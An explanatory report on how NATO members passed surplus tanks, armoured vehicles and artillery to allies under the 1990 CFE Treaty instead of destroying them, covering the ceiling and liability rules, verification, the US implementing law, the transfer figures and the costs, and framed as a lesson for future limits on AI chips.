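# How NATO passed surplus weapons to allies under the CFE Treaty, and what this suggests for limits on AI chips

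## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and what was cascading?

Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris in November 1990, the United States had to give up about 1,900 of the tanks it kept in Europe. It could, for example, destroy an M60 stationed in Germany, or send it to the Turkish army, and Turkey would then destroy an older tank of its own. Either way, Europe ended up with one tank fewer, but sending the M60 to Turkey kept it in service and removed the older tank instead.

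Cascading meant giving another state on the same side surplus weapons of a kind that the treaty limited, instead of destroying them. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) reports that NATO's defence ministers endorsed a plan for such transfers in December 1990, a month after the treaty was signed. It lists the transfer of American M60 tanks to Turkey among the first arrangements. A history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, treats "cascading" as slang for a "treaty-authorized transfer". By October 1993, a British minister was using the word in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1993).

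An agreement to limit AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, could raise the same choice. A country or company with too many chips might destroy the surplus or transfer it to someone the agreement allows to hold it. NATO governments transferred surplus tanks on a large scale and left records of the transfers.

### What the treaty was for

In the treaty's preamble, reproduced by NTI (1990), the signatories committed to the goal of a secure and stable balance of conventional forces "at lower levels than heretofore". They also aimed to remove disparities "prejudicial to stability and security" and, "as a matter of high priority", to end any state's capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action in Europe. The wording is almost unchanged from the January 1989 negotiating mandate, which FAS's *CFE Chronology* summarises.

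In the spring of 1989, NATO had roughly 23,700 tanks in the area that the treaty came to cover, while the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, had more than 56,000. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney gave these figures at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, published as *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991). Western governments feared that the Pact could attack with little warning, or overwhelm them by mobilising forces from inside the Soviet Union.

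Earlier talks, held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, had tried to deal with this by counting soldiers. They produced nothing, largely because the two sides never agreed how many soldiers the Pact had. In 1976, for instance, the Pact declared 815,000 ground troops, while NATO estimated 956,000. In the new negotiations the Western side turned to hardware, particularly the equipment an army would need for an offensive, as FAS's *Inspections and Verification* (part of the Senate committee's report on the treaty) explains.

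The aims in the preamble concern numbers and balance. Neither these aims nor the treaty's limits address the quality of weapons. Koulik and Kokoski point out that the treaty did not restrict production and that every party could modernise its forces. A state could replace a poor tank with a good one without affecting its compliance.

### What counted, and where

The treaty capped five kinds of weapon, together called treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. A battle tank is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. Armoured combat vehicles include troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and lighter vehicles with heavy guns. Artillery covers guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers with a calibre of 100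 millimetres or more. A helicopter counts only if it can fire guided weapons and has an integrated system for aiming them.

Any weapon that met a treaty definition counted as one, whatever its age. A worn-out tank from the 1950s used up as much of a country's allowance as a new one, so every army had a reason to fill its allowance with the best tanks it could get. Some weapons were exempt, including those still being manufactured, those used only for research, museum pieces, and those awaiting export.

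The limits applied only within the area of application, which was the signatories' land in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands. American tanks therefore counted if they were in Germany but not if they were in Texas. The area excluded the part of Turkey south and east of a line that the negotiators drew across the country.

Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 items of treaty-limited equipment east of the Urals, out of the treaty area, according to the FAS chronology. The treaty required reductions only in equipment that was inside the area at signature. After months of dispute, Moscow promised in June 1991 to eliminate at least 14,500 of the moved items anyway.

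### From group ceilings to one subtraction

The treaty divided its parties into two groups, NATO's members and the Warsaw Pact's, and set the same ceilings for each. The holdings in the table are the figures that states exchanged in February 1991, as Koulik and Kokoski report them.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | NATO group's holdings | Warsaw Pact group's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
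| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

The eastern tank figure is far below Cheney's 56,000, mainly because of the Soviet withdrawals and because East Germany's tanks were by then counted as NATO's. NATO exceeded its limits only in the three categories of ground weapons, so it did not need to transfer aircraft or helicopters.

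The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and in May 1992 the Soviet Union's successor states divided its allowance among themselves at Tashkent. Under the treaty, however, these states and the Pact's other former members were still one group.

Two further rules kept weapons from being concentrated in one place. First, no single state could hold more than about a third of the combined total, which in practice constrained only the Soviet Union. Second, the treaty area was divided into zones with separate limits. The flank zone matters most for cascading. On NATO's side, it covered Greece, Iceland, Norway and the part of Turkey inside the treaty area. Each group could keep no more than 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units in the flank zone.

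The limit on NATO's sixteen members as a group did not determine how much each country had to scrap. The members of each group therefore agreed on shares, and each state then notified all the other parties of the most it would hold in each category. The treaty's term for this figure is "maximum level for holdings", but this report uses "national ceiling". The Warsaw Pact states set their ceilings in a formal treaty at Budapest, while NATO's members agreed on theirs informally in Brussels. The NATO members' tank ceilings added up to 19,142, somewhat below the group's limit.

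With a national ceiling in hand, the rest is subtraction. The United States had 5,904 tanks in the area and a ceiling of 4,006:

5,904 − 4,006 = 1,898

That difference was its reduction liability, the number of tanks it had to destroy or otherwise put out of military use under the treaty's procedures. States cut up most of these tanks, but they could also convert a few into bulldozers or fire-fighting vehicles, put some on static display, or use some as targets. A state could not meet its liability by moving tanks out of Europe after the signing. Other parties had the right to send inspectors to watch the reductions.

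Some states were below their ceilings in some categories. Turkey held 1,502 armoured combat vehicles against a ceiling of 3,120, so it could accept another 1,618 before it had to scrap any. But it held 2,823 tanks against a ceiling of 2,795, which put it 28 over. Every tank it received therefore meant it had to destroy one more of its own, which is why the M60 at the start of this section is paired with a destruction.

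### The timetable, and the treaty today

States had 40 months to make their reductions, from 17 July 1992, when they began to apply the treaty provisionally, to 17 November 1995. Many sources, including the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), give 9 November 1992 as the date of entry into force. That is when the treaty formally took effect, after Belarus and Kazakhstan became the last two states to ratify it at the end of October.

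Each state had to complete a quarter of its reduction liability in every category within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 months, and all of it within 40 months. The ceilings did not bind until the 40 months were up, which left time to move equipment around first. By November 1995 every NATO member had met its goals and both groups were under their ceilings, although Belarus, short of money, had missed its deadline. Counts of the total vary with the period and what is included. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* reports more than 52,000 weapons reduced between 1992 and 2008, while the German government reports some 60,000 destroyed by the mid-1990s.

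The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) reports that Russia withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, that the NATO states that belong to it then suspended it, and that Germany still intends to keep within its national ceilings. New talks look unlikely. The head of the Russian delegation, Yulia Zhdanova, called them unviable unless they address the root causes of the present security crisis, according to *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026), a report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil on 5 December 2026.

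### Why NATO had the wrong tanks in the wrong places

The subtraction counted all tanks equally, regardless of quality. This was awkward within NATO because the armies with better equipment had the big liabilities.

Germany had the largest surplus. Unification in October 1990 had added the East German army's stock to the West German one, leaving the country with 7,000 tanks against a ceiling of 4,166. Across all five categories it had to shed about half of what it held, more than any other state in either group. Much of this was Soviet-designed equipment that no NATO member was eager to adopt, but Germany also had West German Leopard 1 tanks to spare. The United States had 1,898 surplus tanks, and the Netherlands had a smaller surplus, with 913 tanks against a ceiling of 743.

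Greece and Turkey, meanwhile, had to lose only 144 and 28 tanks. Left to itself, then, the treaty would have had the Americans and the Dutch cutting up fairly modern tanks while the two southern allies went on driving older ones, all of it in perfect compliance. ("Modern" is relative here. The M60 and the Leopard 1 were both designs of about thirty years' standing, and they were surplus partly because their owners had better.)

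According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), cascading let NATO members with too many newer weapons hand them to members with older ones, so that "only the oldest armaments in each category need be destroyed". The inspection agency's history adds that donors did this to avoid the cost of destroying their surplus and to give the alliance's armies newer, more uniform equipment. Members transferred about 2,450 tanks this way. But shipping tanks south did not by itself end a donor's obligation to destroy equipment. Another member of the group had to have room for the tanks under its own ceiling or take over the obligation.

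## How did the treaty let a state give away surplus tanks instead of destroying them?

Two articles of the treaty made cascading possible. Article VII covers national ceilings, and Article VIII covers reduction liabilities, the numbers of weapons that states had to destroy. Neither article mentions transfers. In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, a gift of tanks appears only as a change in these figures. The giver's liability goes down, and an ally's holdings or liability goes up by the same number.

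### Changing a ceiling

Each state told all the others its ceilings when it signed. Paragraph 3 of Article VII let it change them later with at least 90 days' notice. If an increase would have taken its group over a limit, either for the whole treaty area or for a zone within it, other members of the group had to lower their ceilings to compensate, beforehand or at the same time. The members of a group settled this among themselves, and the other group received the notice but had no vote.

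NATO's members could together have raised their ceilings by another 858 tanks, 1,714 artillery pieces and only 178 armoured combat vehicles before any of them had to lower its own.

Under paragraph 6, a fall in one state's holdings gave no other state the right to a higher ceiling. If Belgium scrapped 50 tanks, for example, Denmark could not automatically raise its ceiling by 50. Belgium's ceiling would still be 334 tanks, and it could buy 50 new ones the following year. Denmark would have to give notice of an increase in its own ceiling, and once NATO had no unallocated room left under its overall limit, Belgium or another ally would have to give notice of a cut in theirs.

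A gift of tanks did not in itself require a new ceiling. The State Department's commentary on the treaty, hosted by FAS as *Article VI*, states that the existing ceilings did not apply until the reduction period ended. A country could therefore take delivery of modern tanks first and get rid of its old ones afterwards.

### Lowering a liability

Paragraph 7 of Article VIII set the least that a state had to destroy in each category:

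reduction liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater) − national ceiling

The phrase "whichever was greater" kept states from shrinking their liability by moving equipment out of Europe between the treaty's signing and its entry into force.

Cascading depended on an exception in paragraph 8. A state could notify a lower reduction liability if one or more members of its group notified a matching increase, either beforehand or at the same time. An ally with enough room under its ceiling could notify the increase in its holdings and keep the extra tanks. An ally already at its ceiling had to add the increase to its own reduction liability and destroy as many tanks as it received.

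GAO (1993), the audit office of the US Congress, describes the mechanism similarly and reports that the United States eliminated its entire liability this way before November 1993. Transfers reduced a state's liability only if they were made within its group, so Germany could not have reduced its liability by giving tanks to Poland, however friendly the two countries had become.

The only condition on the equipment the recipient destroyed, set in paragraph 5, was that it had to be among the weapons that states had declared in the treaty area at signature, so nobody could bring in scrap from elsewhere and cut it up for credit. The articles set no condition about age or quality, so the recipient could choose to destroy its worst tanks.

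### A worked ledger

Suppose a donor has 1,000 modern tanks and a ceiling of 700, so its liability is 300. It gives 300 tanks to an ally instead of destroying them.

An ally with 500 old tanks and a ceiling of 500 can't increase its total. If a donor that has to destroy 300 tanks gives the ally 300 modern ones instead, the donor no longer has to destroy any, but the ally has to destroy 300. The ally destroys 300 of its old tanks and still has 500.

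Now suppose the ally has the same ceiling but only 350 old tanks. It has headroom for 150 more, so it can accept 150 of the gifts without destroying anything. It takes on a liability for the other 150, which it meets by destroying 150 of its old tanks. This ally also ends up with 500 tanks.

| Recipient | What the donor does | Tanks destroyed | Modern tanks left | Old tanks left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
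| Full (500 old tanks) | Destroys its surplus | 300 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Full (500 old tanks) | Gives its surplus away | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Has headroom (350 old tanks) | Destroys its surplus | 300 | 700 | 350 | 1,050 |
| Has headroom (350 old tanks) | Gives its surplus away | 150 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

If the recipient is already at its ceiling, the gift doesn't change how many tanks are destroyed, but 1,000 modern tanks survive instead of 700. If the recipient has room under its ceiling, the gift also halves the number destroyed, and the two countries end up with 150 more tanks than if the donor had scrapped its surplus. Both outcomes comply with the treaty because neither country exceeds its ceiling.

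More generally, if the donor's surplus is *s*, the gift is *g* (no larger than *s*) and the recipient's headroom is *h*, then:

tanks destroyed = *s* − the smaller of *g* and *h*

If the recipient has enough old tanks to destroy, *g* more modern tanks survive in every case.

Gifts of surplus equipment made it much cheaper for allies to use their existing headroom. The ally with 350 tanks was free to buy 150 new ones, which would also have brought the total to 1,200, but given the expense, it might well have left the headroom unused for years.

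The two countries could have reached the same combined mix of tanks without transferring any. The donor could have raised its ceiling to 1,000 while the full ally lowered its own to 200 and destroyed 300 old tanks. Paragraph 3 of Article VII allowed the change of ceilings, and paragraph 8 of Article VIII allowed the matching change of liabilities. Under cascading, however, the recipient got the donor's surplus tanks in return for destroying its old ones.

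### How much headroom NATO had

How far gifts could reduce destruction in practice depended on how many NATO members were below their ceilings. The next table shows the liabilities of members above their ceilings and the headroom of members below theirs for the three kinds of ground weapon. I calculated both from the holdings and ceilings that Koulik and Kokoski list.

| Category | Combined liabilities | Combined headroom | Headroom as a share of liabilities |
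|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 5,480 | 256 | 5% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 7,511 | 3,105 | 41% |
| Artillery pieces | 2,646 | 188 | 7% |

The rules therefore came close to requiring the alliance to destroy one tank for every tank its members passed on. Only Italy and Portugal had room for more tanks under their ceilings. Italy received none, and Portugal had room for 154. Of the roughly 2,450 tanks that NATO members passed on, at most 154 could be transferred without destroying another tank somewhere in the alliance, unless a recipient first raised its ceiling.

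Turkey could add 1,618 armoured combat vehicles, Greece 893, Spain 332, Portugal 183 and Norway 79. If NATO had filled all this room with surplus vehicles, its members would have avoided about two-fifths of the destruction they were otherwise liable for. They transferred far fewer, 1,274 according to the inspection agency's history on the FAS site, though every country that received any was below its ceiling.

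NATO's members deliberately created this headroom when they chose their own ceilings. They could have set Turkey's ceiling for armoured vehicles close to the number it already held, but they set it at more than twice that number.

### The limit on the flanks

Most of the tanks were bound for Greece and Turkey, which were in the flank zone, where Article V also limited each group of states to 4,700 tanks. This limit was the 20,000 tanks each group could have in the whole treaty area minus the 15,300 it could have outside the flanks. On the eastern side, the zone included Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts.

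The flank limits were meant to stop forces that left central Europe from piling up at its edges. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) describes the flank zone as a safeguard against new regional build-ups. The limits constrained the Soviet Union most. After Bulgaria and Romania took their shares, it could keep only 1,850 tanks in active units across its four flank districts, out of a national ceiling of 13,150. Russia later asked for the flank limits to be lifted or suspended, according to a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces, and NATO refused. A compromise, on which the Pentagon official Slocombe testified to the US Senate, took effect in May 1997. It kept the limits but reduced the area they covered.

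NATO's flank members could not get round the sub-ceiling by putting surplus weapons in storage. The sub-ceiling covered only weapons in active units, but ground weapons counted as inactive only if they stood in special storage sites, with a fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates for equipment. The treaty allowed such sites only outside the flank zone, with a limited exception for two Soviet districts. A tank parked in an ordinary Greek or Turkish depot therefore counted as active.

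The national tank ceilings of NATO's flank members filled the sub-ceiling exactly:

Greece 1,735 + Turkey 2,795 + Norway 170 + Iceland 0 = 4,700

When the treaty was signed, these countries together held 4,907 tanks, 207 more than it allowed them. They had to get rid of those 207 even if they received none from allies, and one more for each tank they did receive. None of them could raise its ceiling unless another flank member lowered its own. Greece and Turkey therefore could not use NATO's slack of 858 tanks, although Spain, Portugal or Denmark could have.

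The sub-ceiling limited how many tanks could be on the southern flank at the end of the reductions, but not how many could arrive. In principle, NATO could have replaced every old tank in Greece and Turkey with a better one. The limit hardly restrained deliveries of armoured combat vehicles. NATO's flank members held 3,289 of these against a sub-ceiling of 5,900, and their national ceilings added up to 5,879, so they could take in another 2,590 before they had to destroy any. Their combined artillery holdings, however, were already within 50 pieces of their combined ceilings.

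Permanent gifts of tanks fell under the treaty's ordinary ceilings. Koulik and Kokoski describe a much stricter limit on transfers into the flank zone, of 459 tanks in all and 153 for any one country. Those numbers are Article V's limits on temporary deployments, which let allies send reinforcements to a flank member beyond the limit of 4,700. The plan that Koulik and Kokoski themselves reproduce has 1,050 tanks going to Turkey and 700 to Greece, which a limit of 153 per country would have ruled out.

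### What other states could see

A transfer showed up in several sets of figures. States exchanged data on their holdings at signature, when the treaty took effect, and every year after that. Within 30 days of entry into force, each state had to notify all the others of its reduction liability. To lower that figure later, a donor had to cite a matching notice from an ally. Russia could compare the two notices and see, for instance, that the American liability had fallen while a southern ally's had risen.

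The former Soviet republics' failure to produce matching notices showed that the notices were a real safeguard. GAO found that in November 1993 the republics had still not agreed how much equipment each owned. Russia claimed to have transferred equipment to other republics, but they had not accepted all of it. By Russia's figures, Azerbaijan had to destroy up to 939 armoured combat vehicles, Armenia 159 and Georgia 72, but Georgia reported that it had nothing to destroy. Together, the republics had declared 3,469 fewer weapons for reduction than the Soviet Union had promised.

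Inspectors could check the figures on the ground in two ways. One was to visit military sites and compare the number and type of weapons there with the declared inventory. Each team had up to nine inspectors, and the host state could keep them out of places it designated as sensitive. Quotas limited these visits. In the first four months, each state had to accept one visit for every five of its "objects of verification" (units, depots, airfields and similar sites), and in each of the following three years, one for every ten. Turkey had declared 150 such objects in early 1991 and Greece 61, so in each of those three years Turkey would have had to accept about 15 visits and Greece about 6.

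Inspectors could also watch the destruction itself. A state had to announce its plans at least 15 days before it began, and it could not turn inspectors away. No quota limited these inspections. According to GAO, the inspected country had to lay out each weapon as a complete set, with a tank's turret beside its own hull and gun. In one case, a former Warsaw Pact country reported 60 tanks destroyed but properly showed inspectors the remains of only 39.

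This second check was the more useful one for NATO's transfers, because the recipient offset the weapons it received by destroying old equipment, but few people carried it out. The treaty allowed a state up to five inspections a year within its own group, but NATO's members agreed not to inspect one another. That left only the former Warsaw Pact countries, which were short of money and, in some cases, at war. By July 1993 they had conducted about 60 inspections of reductions, against 264 by NATO countries. In the first four months they used only half of the site inspections they were entitled to, and Russia was the only former Soviet republic to carry out any. The transfers were easy to follow in the records, but outsiders verified much less of the destruction.

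### Did the negotiators see it coming?

NATO's side was certainly thinking about transfers before the treaty was signed. The best evidence is *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser, 1990), a report that Argonne National Laboratory wrote for the US Department of Energy in July 1990, four months before the signing. It compares the two alliances' drafts and lists the practical problems that an agreement would create for the United States. These include how to make sure that the allies follow a rule of "newest retained/oldest destroyed" and how to plan for "cascading" equipment to other countries while destroying the excess. Houser says NATO should work this out in its own council.

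The drafts also show where the rule on ceilings came from. NATO had already proposed that any state could change its national maximum, but if this would put the group over its limit, an ally's maximum had to fall to compensate. Paragraph 3 of Article VII is the same rule with a 90-day requirement added. A separate article in NATO's draft reserved the right to replace and modernise equipment within the treaty area. The draft also required states to make their reductions by destroying weapons, which NATO evidently considered compatible with choosing for itself which weapons to destroy.

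The Warsaw Pact proposed that each country make its own reductions, with a cap on each type of weapon it could keep, and France agreed. Some NATO officials conceded that this would be the easiest approach politically and legally, since the talks were formally among 23 separate states, not between two alliances. NATO nevertheless held that each alliance should divide up the reductions internally. If each state had been required to destroy its own surplus, with no way to transfer the liability, cascading weapons to allies would have been pointless. The final text set the national ceilings the East wanted but let NATO members shift equipment and liabilities among themselves within those limits.

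It is harder to tell whether Soviet negotiators had gifts between allies in mind. The eastern draft used "transfers" to mean movements of troops and weapons into the treaty area from outside. It would have limited these movements and required states to announce them 42 days ahead. It also contained a general clause against circumvention that barred states from upsetting the stable balance between the two groups. Under the signed treaty, states could take disputes about circumvention to the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the parties.

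Houser addressed his questions about cascading to American planners, so they do not show that anyone raised the subject in the Vienna negotiations. But the Soviet Union agreed to paragraph 8, and it would have been hard to miss that the paragraph allowed one ally to take over another's surplus. Koulik, a Soviet researcher, and his Canadian co-author wrote in October 1991 that the treaty anticipated cascading as a way to spare modern weapons from destruction.

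## Who gave what to whom, and who paid?

NATO's members began matching surplus weapons to takers within weeks of signing the treaty. Koulik and Kokoski reproduce a list, current on 11 December 1990, of what six countries had by then arranged to accept: Denmark, Greece, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Spain was to get 530 American M60 tanks, for instance, and Denmark 110 German Leopard 1s. (The list also has Portugal taking 800 M60s, which must be a misprint for 80, since Portugal's ceiling was 300 tanks of every kind.)

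The United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy donated the weapons. Each exceeded its ceiling in at least one category of ground weapons. So did Britain, France and Belgium, but they gave nothing away. Most of the equipment went from central Europe, where NATO had kept the bulk of its forces, to the alliance's northern and southern edges.

According to GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993), NATO's Infrastructure Committee and Payments and Progress Committee, which handled common funding, oversaw the programme. The US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, managed the American share.

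The first full plan covered 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armoured combat vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. The inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site describes the final distribution as only slightly different. That is fair for tanks, which fell to 2,450, but artillery rose to 482. The United States gave exactly 180 artillery pieces, so the early figure may have left out the German and Dutch ones.

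The programme started in August 1992 (Block, *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race*, *Independent*, 1993), a month after states began to apply the treaty. Deliveries seem to have been quick, since GAO's *Greece and Turkey* (1995) dates about 70% of American deliveries to those two countries to the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 1992. Either the Americans moved some 1,500 heavy weapons in two months, or some shipments began before the official start.

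By 19 February 1993 the United States had shipped 1,791 of the 2,809 items it then planned to give. Norway had received nearly all of its share, Spain had received 96 of its 434 items, and Portugal had not yet received any tanks. The United States shipped the rest before November.

### The American law

The United States could already give surplus weapons to countries on and around NATO's southern flank. GAO's *Security Assistance* (1993) explains that this arrangement covered Greece, Turkey and Portugal but not Spain or Norway, and that recipients had to pay for packing and transport. Congress passed a separate law for the treaty transfers, the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*.

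The House of Representatives approved the bill on 19 November 1991, exactly a year after the treaty was signed. Only two members spoke, both in favour, according to the Congressional Record's *House Debate on Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991). President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December. In his signing statement, he described the transfers as serving American security interests (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

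The act intended the programme to strengthen NATO's forces, make their equipment more uniform and spread the burden of defence more evenly among the allies. None of these aims concerned arms control, although the act required the President to stay within the country's treaty obligations.

The President could give away tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, but no aircraft or helicopters. The weapons had to have been in American stocks inside the treaty area on the day the treaty was signed, and the President had to determine that US forces there did not need them. Only NATO members that were parties to the treaty could receive the weapons, and the transfers could be free of charge.

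Several conditions came with this authority:

- The President had to notify the foreign affairs committees of both houses at least 15 days before each transfer.
- By 1 February each year, the President had to send Congress a list of the previous year's American transfers and explain how they served the act's aims. The report also had to list transfers by every other NATO country and by the former Warsaw Pact countries.
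- The authority ran out 40 months after the treaty entered into force, except for transfers that the President had already notified.
- For the purposes of American rules on resale, the gifts counted as sales. A recipient therefore needed American consent before passing the weapons to anyone else.
- The President had to ensure that the transfers were consistent with the existing American policy of maintaining the military balance in the Eastern Mediterranean, which in practice meant the balance between Greece and Turkey.

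The administration also asked for authority to provide follow-on support for the transferred equipment, but the bill's sponsors dropped it after some members objected. A presidential memorandum, which appears in the United States Code's *Sec. 2799b* (2020), put the transfers under the policy direction of the Secretary of State, who could decide whether a given transfer took place.

The same act set up the first American programme to help the Soviet Union destroy its nuclear and chemical weapons, with up to $400 million. Congress was stricter about replacements in this programme. Before the United States could give any aid, the President had to certify that the recipient was committed to forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs and to not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed. The part of the act about NATO put no such limit on modernisation, since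 modernising the allies' armies was a large part of its purpose.

### What went where

The fullest count comes from a Pentagon report of 30 August 1994, which the inspection agency's history reproduces.

| Donor | Recipient | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Greece | 671 | 150 | 84 |
| United States | Norway | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| United States | Portugal | 80 | 0 | 0 |
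| United States | Spain | 311 | 100 | 24 |
| United States | Turkey | 932 | 250 | 72 |
| Germany | Denmark | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | Greece | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Germany | Norway | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | Portugal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Germany | Turkey | 85 | 187 | 131 |
| Netherlands | Greece | 169 | 0 | 171 |
| Netherlands | Portugal | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| Italy | Turkey | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2,450** | **1,274** | **482** |

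That makes 4,206 weapons in all. Adding up the same rows by recipient shows how far the programme leaned towards the south-east:

| Recipient | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces | All items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 | 534 | 203 | 1,754 | 42% |
| Greece | 840 | 350 | 255 | 1,445 | 34% |
| Spain | 311 | 100 | 24 | 435 | 10% |
| Portugal | 80 | 154 | 0 | 234 | 6% |
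| Norway | 92 | 136 | 0 | 228 | 5% |
| Denmark | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 3% |

Greece and Turkey together received 3,199 items, or 76 per cent of the total. They received about the same share of the tanks, 69 per cent of the armoured combat vehicles and 95 per cent of the artillery. The remaining 24 artillery pieces went to Spain.

The United States supplied two-thirds of the equipment and four-fifths of the tanks. Congress had expected it to supply much less. Dante Fascell, who introduced the bill in the House, told members that only 30 per cent of the equipment would come from the United States and the other 70 per cent from allies. He gave the same percentages for the costs, where they were about right, and may have applied them to the equipment by mistake.

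Most of the American tanks were M60s, of which 1,310 were the later M60A3 and 683 the older M60A1. Turkey received a newer mix of tanks than Greece. About 70 per cent of its American tanks were M60A3s, while more than half of Greece's were M60A1s. The American armoured combat vehicles were all M113 tracked troop carriers, and the artillery pieces were M110 self-propelled howitzers. Under the 1990 plan, the German and Dutch tanks were to be Leopard 1s.

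In February 1993 the United States had still not decided who would get 110 of the M60A1s. Turkey seems to have received them, because the Pentagon table lists it with 932 American tanks, exactly 110 more than the 822 planned.

GAO also lists 700 M60A1s that the United States gave to Egypt as "Delivered under Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty". This is odd, since Egypt was not a party to the treaty. The notice to Congress dates from the fiscal year that ended seven weeks before the treaty was signed. If these tanks had been in Europe and left before the signing, they would not have been counted, like the equipment that the Soviet Union moved beyond the Urals.

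Official counts of the NATO transfers differ slightly, and the differences between the American counts are trivial. GAO counted 1,993 tanks given by the United States, while the Pentagon counted 1,994. GAO later listed 942 tanks for Turkey, compared with the Pentagon's 932, but only their M60A3 counts differ.

The British figures are harder to use. A parliamentary answer of October 1993 lists 837 tanks, 550 armoured combat vehicles and 72 artillery pieces for Turkey "to date" (Hansard, 1993). The number of armoured vehicles already exceeds the Pentagon's final figure, even though "to date" suggests that deliveries were unfinished. A second answer in Hansard, from January 1995, lists 350 artillery pieces and 1,110 armoured combat vehicles for Greece, and 830 artillery pieces and 200 armoured combat vehicles for Turkey. The minister seems to have swapped the two categories, since Greece received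 350 armoured vehicles and Turkey about 200 artillery pieces. Even with the categories switched back, the 1,110 artillery pieces for Greece and the 830 armoured vehicles for Turkey don't match any figure in the Pentagon table.

Block reported higher tank counts from the British American Security Information Council, a campaigning think-tank, which counted 916 for Greece and 1,057 for Turkey by July 1993. The transfer figures from here on come from the Pentagon table, which is the only one of these counts to cover every donor and recipient, and its rows add up to its totals.

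### How the United States cleared its liability

The United States gave away more than its reduction liability in every category:

| | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction liability | 1,898 | 375 | 109 |
| Given to allies | 1,994 | 636 | 180 |
| Given beyond the liability | 96 | 261 | 71 |

The gifts alone reduced American tank holdings to 3,910, 96 below the ceiling. The United States gave away 428 more items than its liability required, and it could have kept those in Europe and still complied. Giving them away made sense only as military aid. As a result, allies already at their ceilings had to destroy slightly more equipment, while the United States had unused room under its own.

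Although the transfers were enough to clear its liability, the United States also destroyed 643 of its own weapons. These were 639 M47 tanks, nearly all at Buccino in southern Italy, and four howitzers in Germany. The M47s dated from the early 1950s, and the Pentagon had already hired a contractor to cut them up when its lawyers raised a concern about the treaty. They worried that it might require each state to destroy a quarter of its original liability by November 1993, however much it had transferred. For the United States, that would have been nearly 500 tanks.

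No other party had argued for this reading, and it contradicted the official position of NATO and the United States. According to one Pentagon official, several countries would have failed to comply if that reading had applied to everyone. The Pentagon still paid the contractor about $1 million extra to finish two months early. Work at Buccino ended on 12 November 1993, just in time. GAO considered the extra payment avoidable.

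The other donors relied on transfers to different degrees. The Netherlands had to shed 170 tanks and gave away 169 of them. Germany had to shed more than 10,000 ground weapons and gave away 855, or about 8 per cent. Italy gave away 97 of its 619 surplus armoured combat vehicles. Replacing destruction entirely with transfers was mainly an American practice, though the Dutch did the same with their tanks.

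### Who paid

The recipients got their weapons free, and NATO's common infrastructure fund covered most of the other costs. The fund paid for inspecting, repairing and transporting the equipment and, where necessary, for destroying the old weapons that recipients had to give up in exchange. This was more generous than the December 1990 plan, under which recipients were to destroy their excess equipment at their own expense.

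The United States contributed 27.8 per cent of the fund's budget. Britain's defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, wrote in 1993 that the country was not participating in cascading, but Block pointed out that British contributions to the fund were helping to pay for the transport.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, said that giving the equipment away cost the United States less than destroying it. GAO provides enough figures for a rough check. The American share of the NATO programme came to about $21 million. If that was the usual 27.8 per cent, the whole programme cost around $76 million:

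$21 million ÷ 0.278 ≈ $76 million

Spread over 4,206 weapons, this is about $18,000 each, of which the United States paid about $5,000. Destroying the 643 old American weapons cost about $5.5 million, or $8,600 each, and nearer $7,000 without the surcharge for speed. So the Joint Chiefs were probably right, though the saving was only a few thousand dollars per weapon. (Costs in Italy may not be a good guide to what it would have cost to cut up M60s in Germany.)

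For NATO as a whole, transferring surplus weapons cost more than destroying them, because the alliance still had to pay to cut up the recipients' old tanks, as well as for repairs and shipping. The United States benefited financially because its allies, in return for keeping the tanks, paid nearly three-quarters of the programme's cost even though two-thirds of the equipment was American.

### What the gifts were worth

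GAO reports that the American equipment sent to Greece was worth $373 million and the equipment sent to Turkey was worth $567 million, about $940 million altogether. These are the Defense Department's figures, which GAO did not verify.

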